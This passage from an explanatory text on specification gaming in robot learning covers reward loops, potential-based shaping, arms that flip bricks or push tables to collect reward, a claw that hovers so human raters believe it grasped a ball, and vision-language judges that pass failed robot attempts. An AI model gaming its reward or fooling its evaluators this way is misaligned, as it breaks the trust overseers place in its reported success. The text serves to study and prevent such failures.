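They also compared how long the computer took to simulate the same number of attempts, up to 20,000 per run. They used three starting arrangements, with the robot and worker crossing paths, meeting head-on or moving in the same direction. Averaged over the three, the running times were:

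| Scanner field | Summed reward | Maximum reward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 hours | 41.3 hours | 25% |
| 1.25 m radius | 65.7 hours | 37.4 hours | 43% |
| 2 m radius | 48.9 hours | 24.6 hours | 50% |

The largest percentage drop in running time was 61%, from about 50 hours to 20, when the robot approached the worker from behind with the 2-metre field. Running time is only an indirect measure of gaming, since attempts also end sooner when the worker gets better at causing collisions. It fell by a quarter even without scanners, when the worker could not set off a scanner and step away. The larger drops with scanners fit the explanation that the stop-and-restart loop was using up the time.

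The new reward improved the search as well. Compared with a worker that moved at random, the worker with the summed reward caused more collisions in 19 of 27 comparisons, and the worker with the maximum reward did so in 24. The range of accidents hardly changed. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into eight or nine types for each set-up, according to details such as direction and speed. Across all nine set-ups, the worker with the summed reward caused 61 of a possible 78 types, the worker with the maximum reward 62 and the random worker 59. The study covers one robot controller, with three runs per configuration, and Huck and colleagues do not claim that the results hold generally.

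A maximum suits this test because one serious collision is enough to expose a flaw, just as the librarian needs the book in only one location. It would be a poor reward for the Lego robot, which could earn a perfect score by touching the path once.

### Loops with a positive total

The Lego robot and the virtual worker both returned to an earlier situation with more reward than they had before. If one lap takes $m$ steps and earns a discounted total of $L$, repeating it forever earns

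$$L+\gamma^{m}L+\gamma^{2m}L+\dots=\frac{L}{1-\gamma^{m}}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a four-step lap, this is about 25 times $L$. If a designer sets a reward of 20 for finishing a task and lets the robot earn 1 on each lap along the way, finishing is the worse choice. The best-known example outside robotics is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which circled through the same targets instead of finishing the race.

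A positive loop is harmless when the task is to go round repeatedly, as it is for a robot that patrols a building. Loops cause trouble when the designer did not intend them, and these unintended loops often come from reward shaping. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it so as to touch it as fast as possible. It is unclear from the entry whether the robot was physical.

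Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and deducted nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, which are also very stable for a bicycle. The list places these circles around the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm reported them around the starting point. Their version fits the reward better, because a bicycle circling the goal never gets closer to it, while one circling the starting point approaches the goal for about half of every lap and collects reward each time.

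A designer can try to discourage such loops by subtracting reward at each step. If a four-step loop earns 2, a penalty above 0.5 per step gives it a negative total. But a robot that loses reward at every step may do best by ending the attempt as quickly as it can, perhaps by crashing. Huck and colleagues warn of both outcomes, where an agent "farms" intermediate rewards or forces an early end.

### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

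Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that doesn't create new profitable loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its **potential**, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

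The robot gains reward for moving to a higher potential and loses it for moving back down.

Take a robot that should drive to a charging dock, and let the potential be minus its distance from the dock in metres. The robot starts 3 metres away, drives to within 1 metre, and returns to where it began. With $\gamma=1$, a bonus that ignores retreat and a potential-based bonus give different totals:

| Step | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based bonus |
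|---|---|---|
| 3 m to 2 m | +1 | (−2) − (−3) = +1 |
| 2 m to 1 m | +1 | (−1) − (−2) = +1 |
| 1 m to 2 m | 0 | (−2) − (−1) = −1 |
| 2 m to 3 m | 0 | (−3) − (−2) = −1 |
| Whole loop | +2 | 0 |

The first bonus has the bicycle's flaw, and the robot can earn 2 on every lap. The second cancels, and it does so for any choice of potential. If the loop passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$ and back to $s_0$, the total is

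$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+[\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_3)]=0$$

because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, a single lap doesn't cancel exactly. The same terms drop out of the discounted sum, however, and after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

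With $\gamma=0.99$, the lap in front of the dock earns about 0.12, the same as the robot would earn by standing still at its starting point for four steps. As $T$ grows, the first term on the right approaches zero if the potentials are bounded. Over an endless run, every policy therefore collects the same bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 3 in this example. A robot that reaches the dock and stops also collects 3, since the potential there is zero. The robot doesn't choose its starting point, so the bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states does not have this form, adding it changes which policy is best for some environment and ordinary reward.

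If a time limit ends each attempt after a fixed number of steps, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the total reward, and the robot gains by finishing somewhere with a high potential. The designer can remove this incentive by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends.

Huck and colleagues could have used the same idea to guide their virtual worker, though they did not try it. With $e^{-d}$ as a potential, the worker would have gained reward for approaching the robot and lost it for stepping away, so repeated near misses would have earned almost nothing. The potential would also have kept the step-by-step guidance that the maximum reward lacks.

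Potential-based shaping does not change how an objective ranks policies, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. The Lego robot's reward for staying on the path was its objective, with no shaping added. Shuttling along the straight scored at least as well under that objective as following the course, and adding a potential would not have changed that. Potential-based shaping also cannot reward a robot for going round a closed track, because a full circuit, like a trip back and forth, ends where it began, and the shaping rewards cancel. A designer who wants laps has to put them into the objective, for example by adding reward for each centimetre forward along the track and subtracting the same amount for each centimetre back. Shuttling then earns no net reward and a full lap earns reward in proportion to its length, but the robot has to measure its position, which the Lego robot could not do.

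Adding a potential function to the reward would likewise not have stopped the Roomba from driving backwards, because the robot would still have had no bumper on its rear. Shaping the shelving robot's reward would stop it from earning a bonus by carrying a book back and forth, but it would still score 3 for three pieces in three locations.

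## Robot arms that moved or turned the wrong object

A robot arm's reward usually depends on the position of another object, whereas a wheeled robot's usually depends on its own position. There is often more than one way for an arm to get the object into place. In one recorded case, an arm turned a brick over instead of stacking it. In another, an arm moved a table instead of the block on top of it. In a third, an arm forced open a gripper that its designers had disabled. The first two cases happened in simulation, and the third probably did too.

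### The brick that the arm turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They modelled the arm closely on a real one in their laboratory at DeepMind, a Jaco with six joints and three fingers. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

At first the arm earned 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. It learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier stages:

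| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |
| Approaching the brick | Rises as the fingers get closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Approaching the stack | Rises as the held brick gets closer to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

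The arm collects reward at every step, so a policy that stacks the bricks by step 50 earns at least 100 per attempt. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp. With a fixed reward for reaching, it learned to grasp faster but still didn't learn to stack. When both bricks started on the table, it learned the whole task only after the researchers included the two rewards that rise with proximity.

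The grasp reward relies on the paper's assumption that a brick can be 3 cm up only "if the arm is holding the brick". But a program has to measure height at a particular point on the brick, and one version of the reward used the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The arm collected the grasp reward by flipping the brick.

The geometry is simple. If $a$ is half the height of the brick and $\theta$ is the angle by which the arm has tipped it, the centre of the bottom face is at height

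$$h_{\text{bottom}}=h_{\text{centre}}-a\cos\theta$$

For an upright brick on the table, $h_{\text{centre}}=a$ and $\theta=0$, so the bottom face is at height zero. Turning the brick upside down makes $\cos\theta=-1$, which puts that face at $2a$, the full height of the brick, although the brick is still resting on the table. Turning the brick therefore supplies some of the height that the designers expected to come only from lifting.

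### A fixed reward or a rising one

Krakovna and colleagues describe the arm as "rewarded for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if a higher face earned more. A reader asked why the arm didn't then put the brick upside down on top of the other one. Krakovna replied that the arm received a fixed shaping reward whenever the bottom face was above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have earned the same reward with more effort.

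The two versions imply different behaviour. If the reward rose with height, flipping the brick would be a poor strategy, and a well-trained arm would hold the brick as high as it could reach. With a fixed reward, the arm gains nothing by raising the brick above 3 cm. A simulated pancake robot did something similar to the first case. According to *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a copy of the public list of gaming cases that includes the Roomba, the robot was scored on the time a pancake spent off the ground, and it learned to throw the pancake as high as possible.

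They also need different repairs. Measuring from a better point on the brick is enough to correct a fixed reward, but not one that rises with the brick's height, because the arm would still earn more by holding the brick in the air than by lowering it onto the other brick.

The correction also makes the case an example of a mistake in reward shaping. Popov and colleagues' reward for the final outcome was for stacked bricks, and they report no trouble with it. Krakovna and colleagues, however, use the case to show how hard it is to specify a desired final outcome. They suggest requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

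Under the fixed reward, flipping the brick earns 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 in an attempt, while stacking earns 100 or more. The shelving robot cuts up the book because nothing else scores higher, whereas the Lego arm had a much better option and hadn't found it. Flipping is easy to discover, and an upside-down brick is probably harder to stack than an upright one, so the arm had little chance of finding the larger reward once it had learned to flip. A shaping reward can therefore do harm even when the intended behaviour still scores highest.

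Popov and colleagues had a similar problem with an arm that picked up the brick properly but then did not stack it. Stacking would have ended the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. If that gap lasts ten steps, the arm loses 2.5 in reward, then gains an extra 0.75 per step, which makes up the loss in four steps. But a learning algorithm that tries small changes to its policy encounters the loss before the gain. In another version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to learn a grip that was useless for stacking.

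The paper doesn't describe step by step how the researchers fixed the flipped-brick problem, but the diagnosis implies that they moved the reference point. The brick's lowest point would be a safe choice, since it is at table height whichever way the brick is lying. The final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

They also eliminated the need for the grasp reward by starting each practice attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task, sometimes with the brick nearly in place. The arm could then learn from the stacking reward alone, which gives nothing for flipping a brick. All ten training runs produced a reliable policy within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The drawback is that this method requires a working controller or a human demonstration before training begins.

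### The table that moved with the block

The second case involves a simulated Fetch, a research robot with a wheeled base and one arm. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* announced eight simulated tasks for robot arms and hands, four of them using the Fetch. In one of these, FetchPush, the arm has to push a block across a table to a target position. The original report of the gaming is an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about the first version of the task, FetchPush-v0. *Goal Misgeneralisation* credits the report to Chopra (2018) and says in a one-line summary that the arm learned to move the table rather than the block. The entry lists the case under reinforcement learning but doesn't give the algorithm, the number of runs or the distance the table moved, so this case is much less well documented than the flipped brick.

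The reward makes the story easy to believe. The task's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Push*, gives two versions. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the position of the block and $\mathbf{g}$ the target, the default reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \lVert\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}\rVert<0.05\text{ m}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the alternative is $r=-\lVert\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}\rVert$, which improves steadily as the block gets closer. Both positions are in global coordinates, meaning that the program measures them from a fixed point in the room.

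Now split the block's position into two parts, $\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ is the position of the table and $\mathbf{q}$ is the position of the block relative to the table. The distance in both rewards becomes

$$\lVert\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{g}\rVert$$

Pushing the block changes $\mathbf{q}$, and pushing the table changes $\mathbf{t}$. Only their sum affects the reward. Suppose the target is 20 cm to the right of the block:

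| Action | Table moves | Block moves on the table | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 0 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| Push the table | 20 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Push both | 12 cm | 8 cm | 0 cm |

The table never has to move more than about 42 cm, because the program places the block and the target at random, each within 15 cm of the gripper's starting point along both horizontal axes. An attempt lasts only two seconds, but that is enough time to push the table gently so that the block moves with it. This works only if the simulated table can slide, which it evidently could in Chopra's version.

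The summary in *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes the target as a point "on the table", which makes the flaw hard to see. The trick works because the target is fixed in the room and the table can slide beneath it. If the target were attached to the table, pushing the table would move the target too and gain nothing. Then $\mathbf{g}$ would equal $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{c}$ for some fixed point $\mathbf{c}$ on the tabletop, and the distance would reduce to $\lVert\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{c}\rVert$, which does not depend on the table's position.

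In FetchPush, a simpler reward of only 0 or −1 has the same loophole as the distance reward, because the definition of success uses the same faulty measurement. OpenAI recommends this version as more realistic for robotics, and a reward of this kind did stop the Lego arm from flipping bricks.

The training method that OpenAI released with the tasks might make the trick easier to learn. Hindsight experience replay recalculates the reward for a failed attempt as if the block's final position had been the target. The arm can then learn from attempts that would otherwise all score −1. But if the arm bumps the table and the block moves 12 cm as a result, the method stores the bump as a successful way of moving a block 12 cm. The recalculation uses only the coordinates of the block and the new target, so it treats a bump and a push alike. It is unclear whether Chopra's arm learned this way.

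A programmer could repair the task by fastening the table to the floor of the simulated room, or by measuring the positions of the block and the target relative to the table. In Dharna and colleagues' terms, the first repair changes the environment and the second changes the score. Neither appears in the Farama Foundation's version history, which lists updates to the underlying software and corrections to how the simulation resets between attempts.

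The choice would matter on a real robot. OpenAI says it used these environments to train models that work on physical robots. A Fetch whose policy had learned to push the table might strain its arm against a heavy table or shove a light one into someone. If the simulated table were fixed in place, the policy would learn that pushing it is useless, which would be untrue of a real table on castors.

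### The gripper that the arm forced open

Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a robot arm to discover many ways of handling a small box on a table. Lehman and colleagues report that Ecarlat's team used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the single best overall. The aim was a collection of controllers that would move the box to as many places on the table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to launch it into a basket.

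In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm nudged the box towards its base, moved the closed gripper near the box, and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart and jammed the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to many different places.

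Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the arm was real or simulated. It was probably simulated, since evolutionary searches of this kind usually need a very large number of trials, but that label is provisional.

The speed of the sweep probably matters. A box that is free to slide resists a slow push only through friction. Take a box of 100 grams and a friction coefficient of 0.5. A slow push meets a resistance of about half a newton, which is too little to open a stiff gripper. If the gripper brings the box to 1 metre per second in 5 thousandths of a second, the average force is

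$$F=\frac{mv}{\Delta t}=\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.005}=20\ \text{newtons}$$

or about 40 times as much. The box pushes back on the fingers with the same force. These numbers are invented, but on a real arm the load would fall on joints that somebody had deliberately locked. It could bend a finger, strip the teeth of a small gear or force the motor backwards, and fingertips sweeping that close to a table could also catch on it. An arm that survived one such grasp might not survive the hundreds of repetitions that a search would ask of it. Unless a simulator models wear and breakage, none of this costs anything.

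Whether this was specification gaming is debatable. The score counted the places the box reached, and the controllers did move the box to those places. But Lehman and colleagues say the forced grasp undermined the intent of the experimenters, who had disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without it. If the aim had been to keep a damaged robot useful, the same motion would have been an impressive success, at least on an arm that could withstand the blows.

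A second story from Lehman and colleagues is closer to that description. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) evolved controllers for a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn towards distant targets. Instead, it turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the momentum swung the whole robot round a little. It repeated this until it reached the target. Since the arm did reach the target as intended, the main result was that the researchers found their bug.

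Lehman and colleagues report no fix for the forced gripper. A designer could end an attempt when the fingers move apart, or limit the force of any contact. FetchPush also locks its gripper shut. Its reward doesn't include a check on the fingers, but one would be easy to add because the program outputs each finger's displacement at every step.

### Different events with the same reading

In all three cases, the program reduces the whole scene to a position or a height and computes the score from that. If $s$ is the full state of the world and $\phi(s)$ is the measurement, then

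$$\text{score}=f(\phi(s))$$

and any two states with the same $\phi(s)$ earn the same score. The designers had one way of reaching a given reading in mind. The arm's search settled on another, either because it was easier to find or because the intended way was blocked.

| What the program measured | Intended event | Other event with the same reading | Measurement that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
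| Height of one face of a brick | Lifting the brick | Turning it over | Height of the brick's lowest point |
| Position of a block in the room | Pushing the block | Pushing the table | Position of the block on the table |
| Position of a box | Pushing with closed fingers | Gripping with forced fingers | Gap between the fingers |

Extra measurements help only against behaviours the designer has already thought of. Lehman and colleagues also describe work by Krcah, who evolved simulated creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of them grew into tall towers and stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. The next creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, almost exactly as the Lego arm raised the bottom of its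 brick. Scoring the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment would have ruled out both tricks, because a tower and a toppling pole always have some part near the ground.

On a real robot, each extra measurement may need its own sensor. Popov and colleagues point out that even locating the two bricks on a real table could require additional equipment. A real version of FetchPush would also need something to track the table.

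## The claw that only appeared to grasp

A designer can have a person watch the robot and judge the result instead of choosing what to measure. OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017, and a simulated robot claw learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to hold the ball. Many robots now learn from AI models that evaluate success from camera images. These models make related mistakes, some of which have carried over to real robot arms.

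### A reward fitted to people's choices

The method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network called a **reward model** then learns a reward $\hat r$ that accounts for the choices. Its predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

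$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}]=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$$

where $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $R_i$ is the clip's total predicted reward. Only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84% and means that no prediction can exceed 95%.

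Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour. In eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

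The claw does not appear in that paper, although Krakovna and colleagues cite it as their source. The first-hand account is a short passage in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI post that announced the work. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) credit the post in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. The case was simulated. OpenAI says it tested its method in "simulated robotics and Atari domains", and the caption to Krakovna and colleagues' animation describes a simulated hand. The post doesn't include the number of comparisons or how often the claw used the trick.

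The formula shows how hovering could receive as much reward as grasping, even though it requires no control of the fingers. If a real grasp and a well-placed hover look the same on screen, people call a tie or choose at random, so the reward model gives both clips the same total. That total is higher than the one for a clip of the claw fumbling beside the ball.

In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model received numerical features of the simulated scene, while people saw only video. If the claw task worked the same way, the reward model had enough information to distinguish hovering from grasping, but it was trained to match the choices of people who lacked that information.

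### What one camera cannot show

Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. A simple camera maps a point at sideways offset $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling all three coordinates leaves the result unchanged, so every point on a straight line through the lens lands on the same spot. Suppose the ball is 1 metre from the camera and the claw is on the same line at 0.8 metres. In the image the claw covers the ball and looks 25% larger than it would at the ball's distance. A viewer who doesn't know how large the claw should look could easily miss this. A second camera at right angles would show the whole 20 cm gap.

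Cameras mounted on a robot's wrist have the same weakness. *ARC* (2026), a paper on AI models that reason about a robot's next movement, includes instructions not to judge distance from the wrist view, because near and far objects look almost the same in it.

To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to estimate. The post does not report how well the claw grasped afterwards.

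Like the flipped brick and the pushed table, the hovering claw earned reward because it gave the same reading as the intended result. With a judge, the confusion can also arise after the reading. If $h(s)$ is the image that reaches the judge from state $s$ of the world, and $D$ is the judge's verdict, the robot's reward is

$$r=D(h(s))$$

If two states produce the same image $h(s)$, even a perfect judge can't tell them apart. If the images differ but the judge $D$ gives the same verdict, the judge is at fault, and more training examples may correct it. The white lines changed $h$, whereas thousands more comparisons of the original video might have made very little difference.

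If a camera checks only book spines, a shelving robot would pass the check even if it left a book's spine in place and put the pages somewhere else.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for one such limit in advance. The standard versions of their robot tasks subtract reward for large motor torques, but they removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque, so training on what people can see wouldn't teach a policy to limit it.

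### A real arm that asked for labels

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a physical seven-jointed Sawyer arm from camera images alone. The success detector was a neural network classifier that estimated the probability that an image showed a finished task. The reward was the logarithm of that probability.

A classifier learns from a limited set of images. As the policy searches for higher reward, it can reach situations unlike any in that set, which the classifier may mistake for success. The policy then learns to return to them.

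To counter this, the robot periodically showed a person the image the classifier had scored highest since the last question. The person said whether it showed a success, and the classifier trained on the answer. It is more common to ask about the images the classifier is least certain of, but that worked less well here. A policy exploits failures that the classifier scores as successes, which are among the highest-scoring images.

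Singh and colleagues also used a second defence, which treats the images that the policy produces as examples of failure and contrasts them with the user's examples of success. They gave the robot 80 success images per task and measured success over 10 trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions to a person | Policy's images as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
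| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 answers for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, or fewer than one for every 200 steps of training. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. The success rates alone are not enough to tell whether the arm was exploiting the fixed classifier or had failed to learn. Ten trials per entry is also a small sample.

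The draping experiment also produced a clear physical case of specification gaming. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy that received only the gripper's position and was rewarded for bringing it close to a target position. The arm moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth over the box.

Asking a person corrects the classifier's misjudgments, but the person labels an image from the robot's own camera. If an unfinished task looks finished in that image, the person is likely to make the same mistake.

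### How often AI judges pass a failed attempt

Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge the robot's performance. It can judge a new task from a written instruction, without a set of images showing success at that task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of these models on 2,831 real-robot episodes and found none that did well across all tasks. They then trained their own judge, RoboReward-8B, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot. This produced better policies than using Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward, but human judgments still worked better.

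The error to worry about when training a robot is a false positive, where the judge passes a failed attempt as a success. *Guardian* (2025) describes a judge that flags 76% of failed executions and passes the other 24%. The paper also mentions a "9% false-positive rate", but that is the share of successful executions that the judge flags as failures.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real. One source consists of 30 scripted kitchen episodes on a real arm, all of them failures. RoboReward-8B marked all 30 as successes. Gemini 3 Flash marked 18 as successes in the main test and 13 in another run.

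A judge can avoid false positives by rejecting everything. One of the 13 judges nearly did, labelling 28 of 30 successes as failures in another of the sources. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, but no judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on small parts making contact.

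The researchers read many of the written explanations from Gemma-4-31B, the runner-up. The model often identified the doubtful point but still reported success. In one episode, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and never reached it, but the model reported that the apple was clearly visible inside. The researchers don't treat these readings as statistical evidence.

Training a judge specifically for robots doesn't guarantee an improvement. All five specialised judges scored below the general models they were built from, two of them only slightly. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that its specialised judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new episodes from one model of robot arm. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, however, it ranked successes above failures slightly less reliably than its base model did.

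A stricter threshold may reduce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge was too optimistic when asked for a yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 cut false positives substantially in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts. A threshold can't help when the judge gives a high probability to a wrong "yes", and training may push a policy toward those cases.

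### Training that opened the wrong drawer

A judge's false-positive rate describes existing attempts, but training on its verdicts can produce many more attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. In a robot nut-assembly example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward predicted by a vision-language model rose during training while true success stayed at zero.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that is harder to notice. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer and rewarded it using Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. The upper drawer was already partly open. Across five training runs, the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points. The share that failed but pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's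 own measurement of the middle drawer, successes rose by 13.9 points and these failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
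| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the last two wrong-drawer rates has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The arm learned the behaviour in simulation and repeated it on hardware. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a randomly chosen success from the initial policy above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but most of those failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54%, close to chance. The drawers were in view, so the problem was mainly in how Robometer evaluated what was visible. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

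Luo and colleagues explain the result with an idealised form of training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ its reward, the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows more change. An outcome at first becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

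Their figures show how this works. The average reward over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Choosing $\beta=0.5$ and treating every attempt of one kind as earning the same reward gives:

| Outcome | Initial share | Average reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
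| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Both kinds of drawer opening become more common as attempts that achieve little become rarer. In the actual training runs, the first two shares ended at about 27% and 25%.

In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted that one of three arrangements would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the arm stacked the wrong cube 69% of the time, up from 20%, and in the other two the rate fell to zero.

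These results qualify an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies in simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer policies also became more successful, but the success rate did not show what they did when they failed.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues removed Robometer's false positives by rendering each attempt again with every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, then having Robometer score the new frames. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the new frames showed it where it began. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%. The method requires a simulator because no one can reset a real drawer in recorded video.

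### Extra cameras and touch

A second camera would probably have shown that the claw wasn't grasping anything, provided that the judge used it. In one FailBench case, a physical UR5 arm tried to pick up some grapes but never closed its gripper. The grapes seemed to be between the fingers from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

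The benchmark's overall results don't show a clear benefit from extra views either. Judges did worst on a set of assembly tasks with three cameras, averaging 0.52, and best on a set with one camera, averaging 0.72. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but three views were evidently not enough for assembly. Cropping helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 when it first marked the part of the scene that would show the outcome and then judged only that part. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong.

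*TaRL* (2026), which derives rewards from touch, points out that rewards based on appearance leave grip stability and applied force largely unobserved. The hovering claw touched nothing, so a fingertip sensor would have shown that it had not grasped the object. A reward for contact alone would have a different loophole, since the claw could press its fingers against the platform.

The most direct evidence that a touch-based reward helps comes from simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), an arm without touch or force sensors learned to shove an object so that it slid to the target, or to roll it there. Adding a touch term to the reward made this behaviour much rarer.

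Even a robot's own joint readings can expose a false success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated episodes that the robot had flagged as successful. Joint readings revealed nearly all the false successes when the robot had to transfer an object, but only some when it had to insert one. Catching the rest reliably required a camera.

Touch can also help a robot carry out a task. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), a robot with touch sensors and no wrist camera succeeded more often than one with a wrist camera and no touch sensors on all three tasks that involved a lot of contact, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. The study gave the touch readings to the policy, so it doesn't show whether they would help a judge. Four of the sources in FailBench include recordings of force or sound, but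 Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions, leaving force and sound for later work.

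## Walking robots and a circuit that exploited the physics around them

A program can score walking without a judge by measuring how far the robot has moved, but even an accurate distance doesn't show how the robot got there. Simulated robots have slid along on their hips, walked upside down and gained energy from mistakes in the simulator. In one physical experiment, a circuit meant to generate a signal instead picked one up from nearby computers.

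### A humanoid on its hips and a hexapod on its back

Both of these walkers came out of searches for variety, like the one that found the forced gripper. For a walking robot, such a search usually sorts gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. For foot $i$ over $T$ steps, this share is

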